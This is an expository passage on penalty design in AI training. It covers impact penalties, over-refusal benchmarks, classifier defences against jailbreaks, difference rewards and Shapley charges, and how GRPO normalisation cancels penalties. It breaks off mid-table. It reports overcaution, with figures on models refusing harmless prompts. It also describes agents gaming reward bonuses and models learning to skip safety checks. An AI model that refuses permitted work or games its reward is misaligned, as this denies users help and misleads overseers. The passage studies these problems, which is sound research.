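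In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measured a change by how many situations it put out of the agent's reach. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the agent can never return to a room with an intact vase, while moving a chair brings a small one because the agent can move it back. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) gave the agent a set of additional goals and penalized actions that changed how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. To discourage the agent from acquiring power, they penalized gains in ability as well as losses, so the penalty can also fall on useful changes.

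Suppose a robot can fetch a box carefully, for a reward of 1 and a measured impact of 2, or carelessly, for a reward of 1.2 and an impact of 3 because it breaks a vase. Doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. If the penalty is λ per unit of impact, the robot's payoff is 1 − 2λ for being careful and 1.2 − 3λ for being careless. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.2, fetches the box carefully if λ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and does nothing if λ is above 0.5. If both ways of fetching the box had the same measured impact, no value of λ would make the robot choose the careful one, just as no penalty works when t equals f.

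The effect of a penalty also depends on the baseline used to measure change. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent in a sushi restaurant that is penalized for departures from the starting state, which gives it a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but can create another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterward, because without the agent the vase would have broken. To avoid both incentives, they compared each action with doing nothing at that step only.

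### Refusals of harmless requests

For a language model, refusing is an easy way to do nothing. Suppose a helpful answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal earns 0, and the trainer subtracts 10 whenever a grader judges an answer unsafe. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers about household chemicals, answering earns 0.5 on average, so training favors it. At 15%, answering earns −0.5 on average, and training pushes the model to refuse the whole topic.

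Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure such mistakes. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, tested 32 models on a much larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful, along with some harmful ones. The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most developers had apparently made their models safer partly by making them refuse more of everything, which raises t and f together. Refusal rates on *OR-Bench* are much higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause mistakes.

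Better detection can weaken this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, the screening cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power required by 23.7%. That increase means 3,800 more refusals per million requests, so even a small f adds up when harmful requests are rare. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), lowered the refusal rate in ordinary use to 0.05%, or 500 in a million. It saved computing power by using a lightweight first check to decide which conversations needed closer screening.

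### Sharper detection and charges scaled to harm

A stricter detection threshold lowers the false-alarm rate f, but it also lowers the detection rate t. It usually raises the ratio t/f, which protects harmless agents, but the penalty may then have to be larger to deter harmful actions that bring the same gain. A larger penalty doesn't work if agents have limited funds or a trainer clips their rewards. Raising t and lowering f at the same time requires a better detector with better information, which costs money and may intrude on privacy. For example, to tax gasoline pollution by vehicle age, California would need to charge drivers for the miles recorded at their inspections, which would give them a reason to tamper with their odometers.

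The other remedy is to make the penalty depend on how much harm an action does. In the first example, the detector flagged 60% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones, and every flag carried a penalty of 10. Suppose the detector also scores severity from 0 to 1, and flagged actions average 0.8 if harmful and 0.1 if harmless. If the penalty is 10 times the score, the average penalty is 4.8 per harmful action and 0.5 per harmless one. The deterrent, which is the difference between the two, rises from 1 to 4.3, and the average penalty for harmless actions falls to a tenth of what it was, even though the detector raises just as many false alarms.

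OpenAI researchers took a similar approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They judged the safety of the model's answer instead of whether the request looked dangerous, and multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward. A flat refusal is safe but not very helpful, so the model gets a higher reward for giving whatever help it safely can. They reported that this made the model more helpful and its remaining mistakes less severe. The method depends on a grader that can judge severity, and a model may learn to write answers whose severity the grader underestimates.

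Scotland's price floor for alcohol is more selective than a single tax on alcohol content, but shops and producers keep the extra money that customers pay, whereas a tax would raise public revenue. Griffith and colleagues estimate that the price floor does more good than the single tax if the heaviest 10% of drinkers, who buy 60% of the alcohol, cause more than 80% of the harm to others. They calculate that taxing different types of drink at different rates could reduce harm by a similar amount without giving the alcohol industry the extra money.

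## Penalties shared by a group, and difference rewards as a remedy

An authority can charge each agent for the harm it does only if the authority can tell which agent caused which harm. A water authority may measure the fertilizer in a lake without knowing which farms it came from, and a trainer may know only whether a team of programs completed its task. In such cases, the charge or reward has to depend on the group's overall result.

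### Splitting the bill

Suppose five factories share a lake. Each gains 3 by dumping its waste, which does 10 of harm to people downstream. The authority can measure the total harm but not who caused it, so it bills the group for the total and each factory pays a fifth. Each factory that dumps adds 10 to the bill but pays only 2 of that, so it gains 1 by dumping. When all five dump, the bill is 50, each pays 10, and each ends up with −7. If none of them dumped, each would have 0.

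The authority charges for all of the harm, but each factory's own dumping raises its penalty by only 2. With n factories, the increase is 10/n. An equal split deters dumping in a group of three, where each factory pays 3.33 for its own dumping, but not in a group of four, where each pays 2.50.

This dilution disappears if the group shares the gains as well as the harm. A factory that received a fifth of every gain and bore a fifth of all harm would lose 1.40 by dumping. A trainer who gives every agent the team's average reward therefore doesn't dilute the penalty, as long as the agents have no private rewards as well.

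### Holmstrom's result on teams

Unequal shares don't solve the problem either. Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyzes teams whose members are paid out of a total that depends on everyone's effort. For a member to work as hard as is best for the team, they have to receive the full value of any extra output their effort produces. So when output rises by 1, every member's pay has to rise by 1. In a team of five, that adds up to 5, but the team has only 1 more to divide. Dividing a bill for harm has the same problem, because each member would have to pay 1 more whenever the harm rose by 1, but the whole bill would rise by only 1.

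Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider, such as the owner of a firm, run a scheme in which the payments don't add up to the output. Suppose each of five partners can produce 10 by making an effort that costs 3. If they split the output equally, a partner who slacks off saves 3 and loses 2, so they all slack off. Now suppose an owner keeps everything unless output reaches 50. A partner who slacks off while the others work saves 3 and loses 10, so all five keep working. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

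However, if the other four slack off, the fifth has no reason to work, because the team will miss the target anyway. The team could also miss it through bad luck. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally produce the best level of effort when members dislike risk. It also showed that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, can produce the best effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that balances the budget.

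### A tax on total pollution

The economist Kathleen Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, the conference version of a 1988 article, applied a similar idea to farm runoff. Authorities can often identify the farms that might be polluting a stream, but they can't measure what each one contributes, and the pollution also depends on the weather. Segerson proposed charging every suspected polluter for the total pollution in the water, an approach economists now call an ambient tax. Each polluter pays

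t × (pollution − target), plus a fixed penalty k if pollution is above the target.

When pollution is below the target, the first term is negative, so the polluter receives a subsidy. The authority can use t alone, k alone, or both.

Suppose the authority charges each of the five factories 1 per unit of total harm, with a target of zero and no fixed penalty. Whatever the others do, a factory that dumps gains 3 and pays 10 more, so it stops. Nobody pays if they all stop, but if they all dumped, each would pay 50 and the authority would collect 250 for harm of 50. The tax avoids dilution because the total collected doesn't have to equal the harm.

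A factory that treats its waste while the other four dump still pays 40. Raising the target to 40 would cut that bill to zero without changing the incentive, but the authority would then owe each factory 40 if all five stopped dumping. Segerson acknowledges that the combined subsidies could far exceed the benefit of cleaner water, since each polluter is paid for the entire reduction.

The fixed penalty alone avoids subsidies, but it may have to be very large. If one farm's effort lowers the chance of missing the target by 1 percentage point, the penalty has to exceed 300 to outweigh a gain of 3. To set the penalty, the authority needs to know how each farm affects the water, which Segerson says would require a model of the watershed. The tax rate t is easier to set if every unit of pollution does the same harm, because t then equals that harm.

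Ambient taxes have been tested in laboratory experiments, with participants playing the polluters. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) found that two kinds of ambient tax brought emissions close to the social optimum when participants couldn't communicate. Changing the pollution level at which the tax began did not affect average emissions, but it increased the losses from differences between participants' decisions. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* found that an ambient tax without a subsidy and a tax on the polluters' inputs were both "very efficient and reliable", and that a fixed group fine did fairly well.

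Communication matters because the tax is designed for polluters who decide separately. Suppose dumping is worth 12 to each of the five factories and causes harm of 10. A factory deciding alone would pay the extra 10 and dump, which is the best outcome overall because the benefit exceeds the harm. But each dumper adds 10 to every factory's bill, or 50 in total, so the factories would all stop if they could make a binding agreement. Neighboring farmers can talk to each other, so they might cut pollution further than is worthwhile.

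They might also object to the tax. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism*, another experimental study, warns that people may find ambient taxes hard to accept even though they work in experiments. The factory that treats its waste and still pays 40 could complain that it is being charged for other factories' pollution.

### Noise from a shared reward

A learning agent has to discover the cost of dumping from its rewards, which also depend on what everyone else did.

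Suppose a trainer rewards each of five agents with the group's total, G, which is all the gains minus all the harm. Each agent that dumps gains 3 and causes 10 in harm, so it changes G by 3 − 10 = −7.

| Other agents dumping | G if the agent dumps | G if it treats its waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | −21 | −14 |
| 4 | −35 | −28 |

Dumping lowers G by 7 in every row. But the agent sees only one value of G per round, and the other agents may act differently in the next round. If it dumps while the others treat their waste, it gets −7. If it then treats its waste while the others dump, it gets −28 and might conclude that treating was the mistake.

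These accidents average out over many rounds. Suppose each of the other agents independently dumps half the time. An agent in a group of n then needs about 4(n − 1) rounds, split equally between dumping and treating, for the average gap between the two to be twice its standard error. That is 16 rounds in a group of five, 400 in a group of 101 and 4,000 in a group of 1,001. The incentive is equally strong in all three groups, but agents in the larger ones take much longer to learn it.

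*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the other agents' contributions as noise in each agent's policy update, and concludes that the variance of the update grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. The paper derives only an upper bound, which doesn't establish this by itself, but the growth is linear when agents act independently and contribute equally, as in the example. If the agents tend to dump at the same times, the variance can grow as fast as the square of their number.

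### Difference rewards

The difference reward removes much of this noise without changing the incentive. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, analyze several versions of it. Let z stand for the actions of all the agents. Agent i's difference reward is

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default).

The default might be to do nothing or, in the lake example, to treat the waste. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

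To see that D_i moves in step with G, suppose agent i switches from action a to action a′ while the others keep doing the same thing. Write G(a) for the group's total when agent i does a, and G(c) for the total when it takes the default. Then D_i changes by

[G(a′) − G(c)] − [G(a) − G(c)] = G(a′) − G(a).

The default term cancels because it doesn't depend on what agent i actually did. An agent can therefore raise its difference reward only by raising the group's total, and both rise by the same amount. This is true for any fixed default and any G.

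In the example, with treating as the default, D_i is −7 for dumping and 0 for treating in every row of the table, so one trial of each action is enough to show which is better. The subtraction removes all the noise here because each dumper does the same harm regardless of what the others do. When the harm from one agent's action depends on the others' actions, some noise remains.

A difference reward has the same effect on choices as a Pigouvian tax. In the two-factory lake example at the start, the difference reward for dumping is −1, and a factory that dumps under the tax of 3 also loses 1. But the difference reward has to replace the agent's private payoff. If a trainer adds it to that payoff instead, the private gain counts twice and the factory still benefits from dumping, as it did under the tax of 1 from the externality formula in *LOPT*.

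### Choosing the default

Any fixed default gives the right incentive, but some leave much more noise than others. Wolpert and Tumer showed this with a game about a crowded bar. Each player picks one of seven nights to attend, and a night is worth little if too few or too many people come. The group's total is the sum over all seven nights. Simple learning agents played the game with four kinds of reward:

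- the group's total
- a difference reward whose default was staying home
- a difference reward whose default was attending every night
- a difference reward whose default was an "average" action, as if the player attended a seventh of every night.

Using the average action as the default quickly led to the best possible result, staying home led to a good one, and attending every night did badly. When the default is attending every night, a player's choice changes attendance only on the six nights it skipped, so its reward depends on how many other people came on those nights and not on the night it picked. When Wolpert and Tumer changed the game so that players attended six nights a week, attending every night was almost the same as the average action and worked about as well. Rewarding each player with the group's total worked adequately with few players but worse as their number grew.

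A good default is therefore close to what the agent usually does. In theory, the reward should be G minus its average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "aristocrat utility". It is harder to use because the probabilities change as the agent learns, which changes the reward too.

Using staying home as the default matches how economists usually make an agent bear its externalities, which is to compare the actual world with one without the agent. This default needs less information than the average default, since a player has to know only the attendance on the night it chose. A trainer may prefer a somewhat noisier default if the whole group's outcome is hard to measure.

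### COMA and Dr.Reinforce

A trainer never observes what would have happened if an agent had taken the default action. It can calculate this if it knows the formula for G or has a simulator it can reset. Otherwise, it has to train a model to predict the outcome.

Foerster and colleagues took the last approach in 2018 with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA). COMA trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the team's total future reward, Q, from the current situation and all the agents' actions. An agent's advantage is the estimate for the actual actions minus the average estimate over that agent's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose the critic estimates −21 if an agent dumps its waste and −14 if it treats it, and the agent does each half the time. The average is −17.5, so the advantage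 is −3.5 for dumping and +3.5 for treating.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argued that such a critic is hard to train because its training targets depend on its own changing estimates. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the same kind of subtraction to the reward at each step, which requires knowing the reward formula. The variant Dr.ReinforceR instead trains a network to predict the reward, which is an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets.

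They tested both on two tasks in a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs for each method and team size. In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies with three agents and struggled with more, though Dr.ReinforceR always did better than COMA. Dr.Reinforce, which used the exact formula, did well at every team size. In the other task, agents pursued a randomly moving prey. With five or eight agents, COMA did worse than agents that learned separately from the shared reward, while Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as Dr.Reinforce.

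These results suggest that an inaccurate model can cancel out the benefit of a difference reward. They may overstate COMA's weakness, however, because the researchers tuned the learning rates with three agents and then used them for larger teams, where COMA might have needed different settings.

Castellini and colleagues also try to prove that Dr.Reinforce has the same expected update as training on the shared reward. They treat the subtracted term as a baseline, which doesn't change the expected update if it doesn't depend on the agent's action. This argument works when an action affects only the current step. But Dr.Reinforce also adds up the difference rewards from later steps, and their subtracted terms depend on states that the agent's action may have changed.

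This gap in the proof can make a penalty disappear. Suppose a factory buries its waste on Monday, and the waste leaks on Tuesday, causing 10 units of harm regardless of what the factory does that day. Monday's reward includes no harm. On Tuesday, the leak lowers both the actual reward and the reward the factory would have received for any other action, so the difference is zero. The factory is never penalized for the leak, even though the leak lowered the group's total by 10. COMA can avoid this problem because its critic also estimates future rewards, provided that the estimates are accurate. The two grid tasks probably didn't expose the problem, since moving toward a landmark or the prey usually brings a reward quickly.

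### Dividing rewards among agents and over time

More recent methods try to handle delayed rewards or to avoid mixing the agents' rewards together. Kapoor and colleagues designed TAR² for teams that receive a single reward at the end of an episode. A neural network divides the reward among the time steps and then among the agents, so that the parts add up to the original reward. The researchers tested TAR² in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft II, in a battle between five marines controlled by learning agents and six controlled by the computer. TAR² worked better than a single reward at the end and two other ways of spreading the reward over time, but it did not match the rewards that the game's designers had built for each step.

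The paper claims that TAR² keeps each agent's policy update in the same direction as the original reward. Its proof shows only that an agent's share is between 0 and 1, which isn't enough if the agent can influence that share. Suppose one action earns the team 10 and the network gives the agent 50% of the credit, while another earns 9 and the network gives it 70%. The agent then receives 5 for the better action and 6.3 for the worse one. Even if the agent also receives the team's whole reward, as in the paper's formula, the worse action still earns it more, 15.3 against 15. Shares that add up to the total can therefore lead agents to compete for credit, much as Holmstrom's argument would predict.

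Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, study situations where each agent's reward is known separately. In a food-gathering game, they show that agents trained on the sum of all rewards learn to cooperate but may learn slowly. Agents trained only on their own rewards can learn faster but may ignore the harm they do to others. Le and Ta's method includes another agent's reward in the sum only from the moment an action could have affected it. If a factory's waste takes three days to reach its neighbor, today's dumping can't have caused the neighbor's losses before then, so the method leaves them out.

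The benefit depends on how closely the agents are connected. If 100 agents never affect each other, the paper's upper bound on the amount of data needed is 100 times lower than for ordinary training. If every agent can quickly affect every other, the bound improves little. The method also can't help an authority that measures only the total pollution in a lake.

Comparing an action with a default takes a lot of computation when the agents are a team of language models. Suppose five models write a program together by exchanging messages, and the trainer scores only the finished program. To calculate a difference reward for one message, the trainer has to replace it with a default, such as an empty message, and have the models redo all the work that came after it. Because language models respond partly at random, the second program may differ for reasons unrelated to the message. Comparing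 the two scores removes the variation from before the message but doubles the variation from after it. Averaging several reruns reduces this noise but takes more computing time.

### Harm that no single agent can prevent

A difference reward can also be zero for every agent even when the group does great harm. This happens when the harm is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than are needed to produce it.

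Suppose the fish in a lake die if at least three of five factories dump their waste. The loss is 50 whether three, four or five factories dump, and each dumper gains 3. The table shows the group's total and two ways to charge each dumper for the harm. The difference charge is the harm that would not have happened if that factory had not dumped.

| Factories dumping | Group's total | Difference charge | Shapley charge |
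|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −35 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 4 | −38 | 0 | 12.50 |
| 3 | −41 | 50 | 16.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When all five factories dump, the fish would die even if one of them stopped, so each factory's difference charge is zero. Each factory gains 3 by dumping and has no reason to stop.

The proof that D_i rises and falls with G still holds. A factory that stops alone lowers the group's total from −35 to −38, because it gives up its gain and saves no fish. The group does better only if three factories stop together. Segerson's tax has the same weakness here, since each factory would pay 50 whether it dumped or not.

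Agents that are still exploring may avoid this trap, depending on how often they dump when training begins. A factory's choice decides whether the fish die only if exactly two of the other four dump. If each dumps with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)². At p = 0.5 the chance is 37.5%, so a factory that dumps faces an average difference charge of 18.75, far more than its gain of 3. At p = 0.95 the chance is only 1.4%, and the average charge is 0.68. The average charge equals the gain when p is about 0.11 or 0.89. Agents that start between those levels learn to dump less, until p falls to about 0.11. Agents that start below 0.11 rarely put the fish at risk, so they learn to dump more, but only up to that level. Agents that start above 0.89 learn to dump all the time.

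### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the harm among all the agents that contributed to it. Suppose the factories start dumping one at a time, and each receives a penalty equal to the harm it adds when it starts. A factory's Shapley value is its average penalty over all possible orders. When all five factories dump, the third to start triggers the whole loss of 50. Each factory comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each one's share is 10.

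A factory that stops dumping pays nothing, because it adds no harm in any order. With five dumpers, stopping therefore saves 10 and gives up 3. The table shows that stopping is also worthwhile with four or three dumpers. Once only two are left, neither has a reason to stop, and a third would have to pay 16.67 to start dumping again. The factories settle on the best outcome, which they can't reach from the same starting point under the difference charge.

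But the Shapley charge can also be smaller than an agent's gain. If the dead fish are worth 12 instead of 50, each of five dumpers pays 2.40 to gain 3, so it keeps dumping. The group's total is then 15 − 12 = 3, whereas it would be 6 with only two dumpers.

Charges based on Shapley values are also too low when each additional dumper does more harm than the one before. Suppose dumping is worth 7 to each factory and k dumpers do 2k² of harm in total. The group does best with two dumpers, for a total of 14 − 8 = 6. A third would raise the harm from 8 to 18, so it would face a difference charge of 10 and stay out. Under Shapley values, the three dumpers split the 18 equally, so the third pays only 6 and joins, which lowers the group's total to 3.

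This happens because Shapley values always add up to the total harm. Gopalakrishnan (2013), in a thesis on cost sharing, contrasts them with charges based on each agent's marginal contribution, which don't balance the budget. When each agent's harm doesn't depend on the others, as in the first example with five factories, the two methods agree and every dumper pays 10.

Shapley values also take more work to calculate. For five agents, calculating the difference charges requires knowing the harm from the actual outcome and from five alternatives, while exact Shapley values require knowing the harm from all 32 possible groups of dumpers. With 20 agents, there are more than a million groups. A trainer can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but most of the groups in that sample will never have occurred, so the charges depend on how well a model predicts the harm those groups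 would have done.

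## Penalties that the training algorithm cancels

Even if a trainer measures exactly how much harm each agent did and subtracts the right amount from its reward, the agent's behavior may not change. Policy-gradient training uses advantages computed from the rewards, and some methods remove the penalty in that computation.

The main example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. The trainer samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward, and calculates each response's advantage as

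(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Some versions of GRPO skip dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Either way, the model learns only from differences in reward within a group.

### Groups in which every response does harm

Suppose a model runs a factory on the two-factory lake, next to a neighbor that treats its waste. Dumping earns 5 and treating earns 3. The trainer samples four responses, and all four dump. Without a penalty, each response earns 5. A penalty of 3 for dumping lowers each reward to 2, and a penalty of 300 lowers it to −295. In all three cases, each reward equals the average of the four, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

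*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, the reward contributes nothing to the update. The update can then come only from a separate term that some trainers add to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with such groups "zero-variance prompts".

If a response does harm with probability p and the responses differ in no other way that affects the reward, the chance that a group of G responses contains no contrast is

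p^G + (1 − p)^G,

a formula that *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives for rewards with two possible values. The table shows how quickly the contrast disappears.

| Chance that a response does harm | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |

This is another form of the slow learning described earlier, in which the trainer has little to compare because the agent almost always does harm. No penalty will teach a model to treat its waste if it never does so, but the penalty starts to work as soon as a group contains a harmless response. For example, if the model treats its waste in one of a group of eight responses and the penalty for dumping is 3, that response gets an advantage of +2.47 and the other seven get −0.35 each.

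*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several remedies. One, DAPO, replaces uniform groups with new samples. This avoids wasted updates but can't produce a harmless response that the model never gives. Another approach uses a language model to repair failed attempts, then trains on the repaired versions. This takes more computing time but can supply the missing harmless response.

### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem, because it erases the size of the penalty. The table shows a group of two responses on the same lake, one that dumps its waste and one that treats it.

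| Penalty for dumping | Reward for dumping | Reward for treating | Advantage of dumping, undivided | Advantage of dumping, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | +1 | +0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| 300 | −295 | 3 | −149 | −0.71 |

With two responses, the gap between the rewards appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels and only its sign remains. A penalty of 3 still works here, just as well as a penalty of 300.

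Losing the penalty's size matters when one habit is useful in most situations and very harmful in a few. Suppose a coding model can skip a safety check. Skipping always saves time worth 1, but on one task in ten it also causes a failure, for which the trainer subtracts 100. If the model can't tell the tasks apart, skipping lowers its reward by an average of 9 per task. But after the division, each of the nine harmless tasks pushes the model toward skipping as strongly as the harmful one pushes it away. Training therefore makes skipping more common, even if the trainer raises the penalty to 1,000.

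Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of information in *GDPO* when a trainer adds several rewards together. They considered two responses that can each earn 0 or 1 on two separate goals, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response meets one goal in the first case and both in the second.

Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group, then add the results. The pair (0, 1) still gives −0.71 and +0.71, but (0, 2) now gives −1.41 and +1.41. Finally, they rescale all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps their overall size stable.

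The trainer applies weights after the separate normalization, so the weights keep their effect. In the safety-check example, a weight above 10 on the penalty would make the tenth task outweigh the time saved on all ten. Normalization still removes the size of the penalty itself. If skipping the check caused a minor failure on one task and a disaster on another, both would count the same unless the trainer gave them separate weights.

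Liu and colleagues tested the method on language models. In a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% under GRPO, and its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2%. In a math task that also rewarded short answers, another small model exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of its answers to competition problems, compared with 10.8% under GRPO, and its accuracy was 29.4%, compared with 23.1%. The gains were mostly smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few tests.

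*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards on a continuous scale. The paper points out that under GRPO, two responses with the same total reward get the same advantage, regardless of how that total was reached. A brilliant but harmful answer can therefore count the same as a mediocre harmless one. This is a defect only if the penalty misstates the harm, because under a correct penalty the two answers are equally good.

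### Large penalties that lose to small rewards

The division can also make the Lagrangian approach fail, which raises a penalty's coefficient until the agent meets a limit. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a car's path and set a target of staying on drivable road 99% of the time. When they added the rewards and penalties together before normalizing, the coefficient for leaving the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target. For much of training, it improved its progress along the route instead.

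Their formulas suggest how this can happen. Suppose the penalty for leaving the road has a weight of 0.99 and progress has a weight of 0.01. In a group where every response leaves the road, all of them receive the same penalty, so their totals differ only in the progress term. Dividing by the spread of those totals cancels the 0.01, and the model learns to make progress as if progress were the only term in the reward. If the trainer normalizes the two terms separately, progress keeps its weight of 0.01 in that group.

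With separate normalization, the car stayed on the road in 92.8% of real driving scenes, up from 88.7% but still short of 99%.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a more extreme case, in which language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based game and received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining difference in reward came from the bonus, and dividing by the spread of rewards scaled it up to the size of a difference between success and failure. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended up making nearly perfect predictions and completing at most 1% of their tasks. Without the division, agents with the bonus completed 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus.

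The same algebra applies to the small penalty that Wang's agents also received for invalid actions. Its coefficient cancels in any group where that penalty accounts for most of the spread in rewards. Dividing by the spread can therefore make a small penalty too strong, just as it can make a large one too weak.

The best fix differed between these studies. When Liu and colleagues dropped the division, their tool-use model never learned the required format. In Wang's game, dropping the division worked well, while separate normalization left the agents less successful than agents trained without the bonus. A trainer can't assume either fix will work on a new task, so it is safer to check how much each penalty contributes to the final advantages.

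### Externalities between responses

In the examples so far, each response's reward depended only on that response, but a reward can also depend on the whole group. For example, a trainer who wants varied answers may penalize responses for resembling one another. Each response can then lower the others' rewards, which is an externality.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO counts this externality with the wrong sign. Suppose a model independently samples K responses to a prompt, and the reward rule treats them all alike. Let own(y) be the expected reward of a response y, and let ext(y) be the expected total reward of the other K − 1 responses when y is in their group. The proof has three steps.

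1. The group's expected total is own(y) + ext(y). To raise that total, training has to reinforce y in proportion to this sum, which gives the externality a weight of +1.
2. GRPO without the division subtracts the group's average from the response's reward. The result equals (K − 1)/K times the gap between that reward and the average of the other K − 1 rewards. The factor (K − 1)/K changes only the size of the update.
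3. The other rewards have an expected average of ext(y)/(K − 1). GRPO therefore reinforces y in proportion to own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1).

So the externality has a weight of −1/(K − 1) instead of +1. The weight is −1 in a group of two, −1/3 in a group of four and −1/7 in a group of eight. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y, so subtracting it only acts as a harmless baseline. When ext(y) varies, a response can raise its advantage by lowering the rewards of the others. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, in which a player can win by making a rival do worse.

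Even a correct Pigouvian tax can fail for this reason. Suppose one policy chooses for both factories on the two-factory lake, and the trainer treats the two choices as a GRPO group. Dumping raises a factory's own payoff by 2 and lowers its neighbor's by 3, so it changes the total by 2 − 3 = −1. But GRPO scores each choice relative to the group average, so training depends on the difference between the two payoffs, which dumping shifts by 2 + 3 = 5 in the dumper's favor. The tax of 3 reduces this shift to 2, so training still favors dumping. For example, if one factory dumps and the other treats its waste, the dumper gets 2 after the tax and its neighbor gets 0. The tax would have to exceed 5 for training to favor treating the waste.

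### Shared penalties that disappear

In a group of two, a penalty applied equally to both answers has no effect. Suppose the answers have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the trainer subtracts 1 from each because they are too similar. The rewards fall to −0.2 and −0.4, and their average falls from 0.7 to −0.3, so the advantages are still +0.1 and −0.1. A penalty of 100 would give the same advantages. The penalty cancels because it reduces own(y) and ext(y) by the same amount, and GRPO subtracts one from the other.

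Larger groups restore part of the penalty. Suppose each response's penalty is the average of its pairwise penalties with the others in a group of K. The penalty has a weight of 2 in the true gradient, because each pairwise penalty applies to both responses, but only (K − 2)/(K − 1) under GRPO. GRPO's weight is a third of the true weight in a group of four and three-sevenths in a group of eight, and it never reaches half.

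A trainer can compensate by multiplying such a penalty by 3 in a group of four, or by 7/3 in a group of eight, but no multiplier helps in a group of two. Gao and colleagues also show that this correction generally fails when a response's reward is its quality multiplied by its distance from the others, because the two responses in a pair then receive different amounts.

A penalty that every member of the group pays equally cancels at any group size. Segerson's tax on total pollution has this form. Suppose a trainer put the choices of the five factories from the earlier example in one GRPO group. Each additional factory that dumped would raise all five bills by 10, which would also raise the average bill by 10. The advantages would therefore reflect only the private gain of 3, and training would favor dumping.

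### An experiment with opinion surveys

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. They wanted the model to give each answer as often as people in that country did.

Each response's reward was twice the share of real respondents who gave the same answer, minus the share of other responses in its group that gave that answer. The first term favors popular answers, and the second stops the model from giving the most popular answer every time. In a group of two, GRPO cancels the second term, so the theory predicted that the model would always choose the majority's answer.

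The table shows the errors after training, measured on 510 new questions as the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and the real ones. The untrained model's error was 0.197. Team-GRPO is the researchers' corrected method.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
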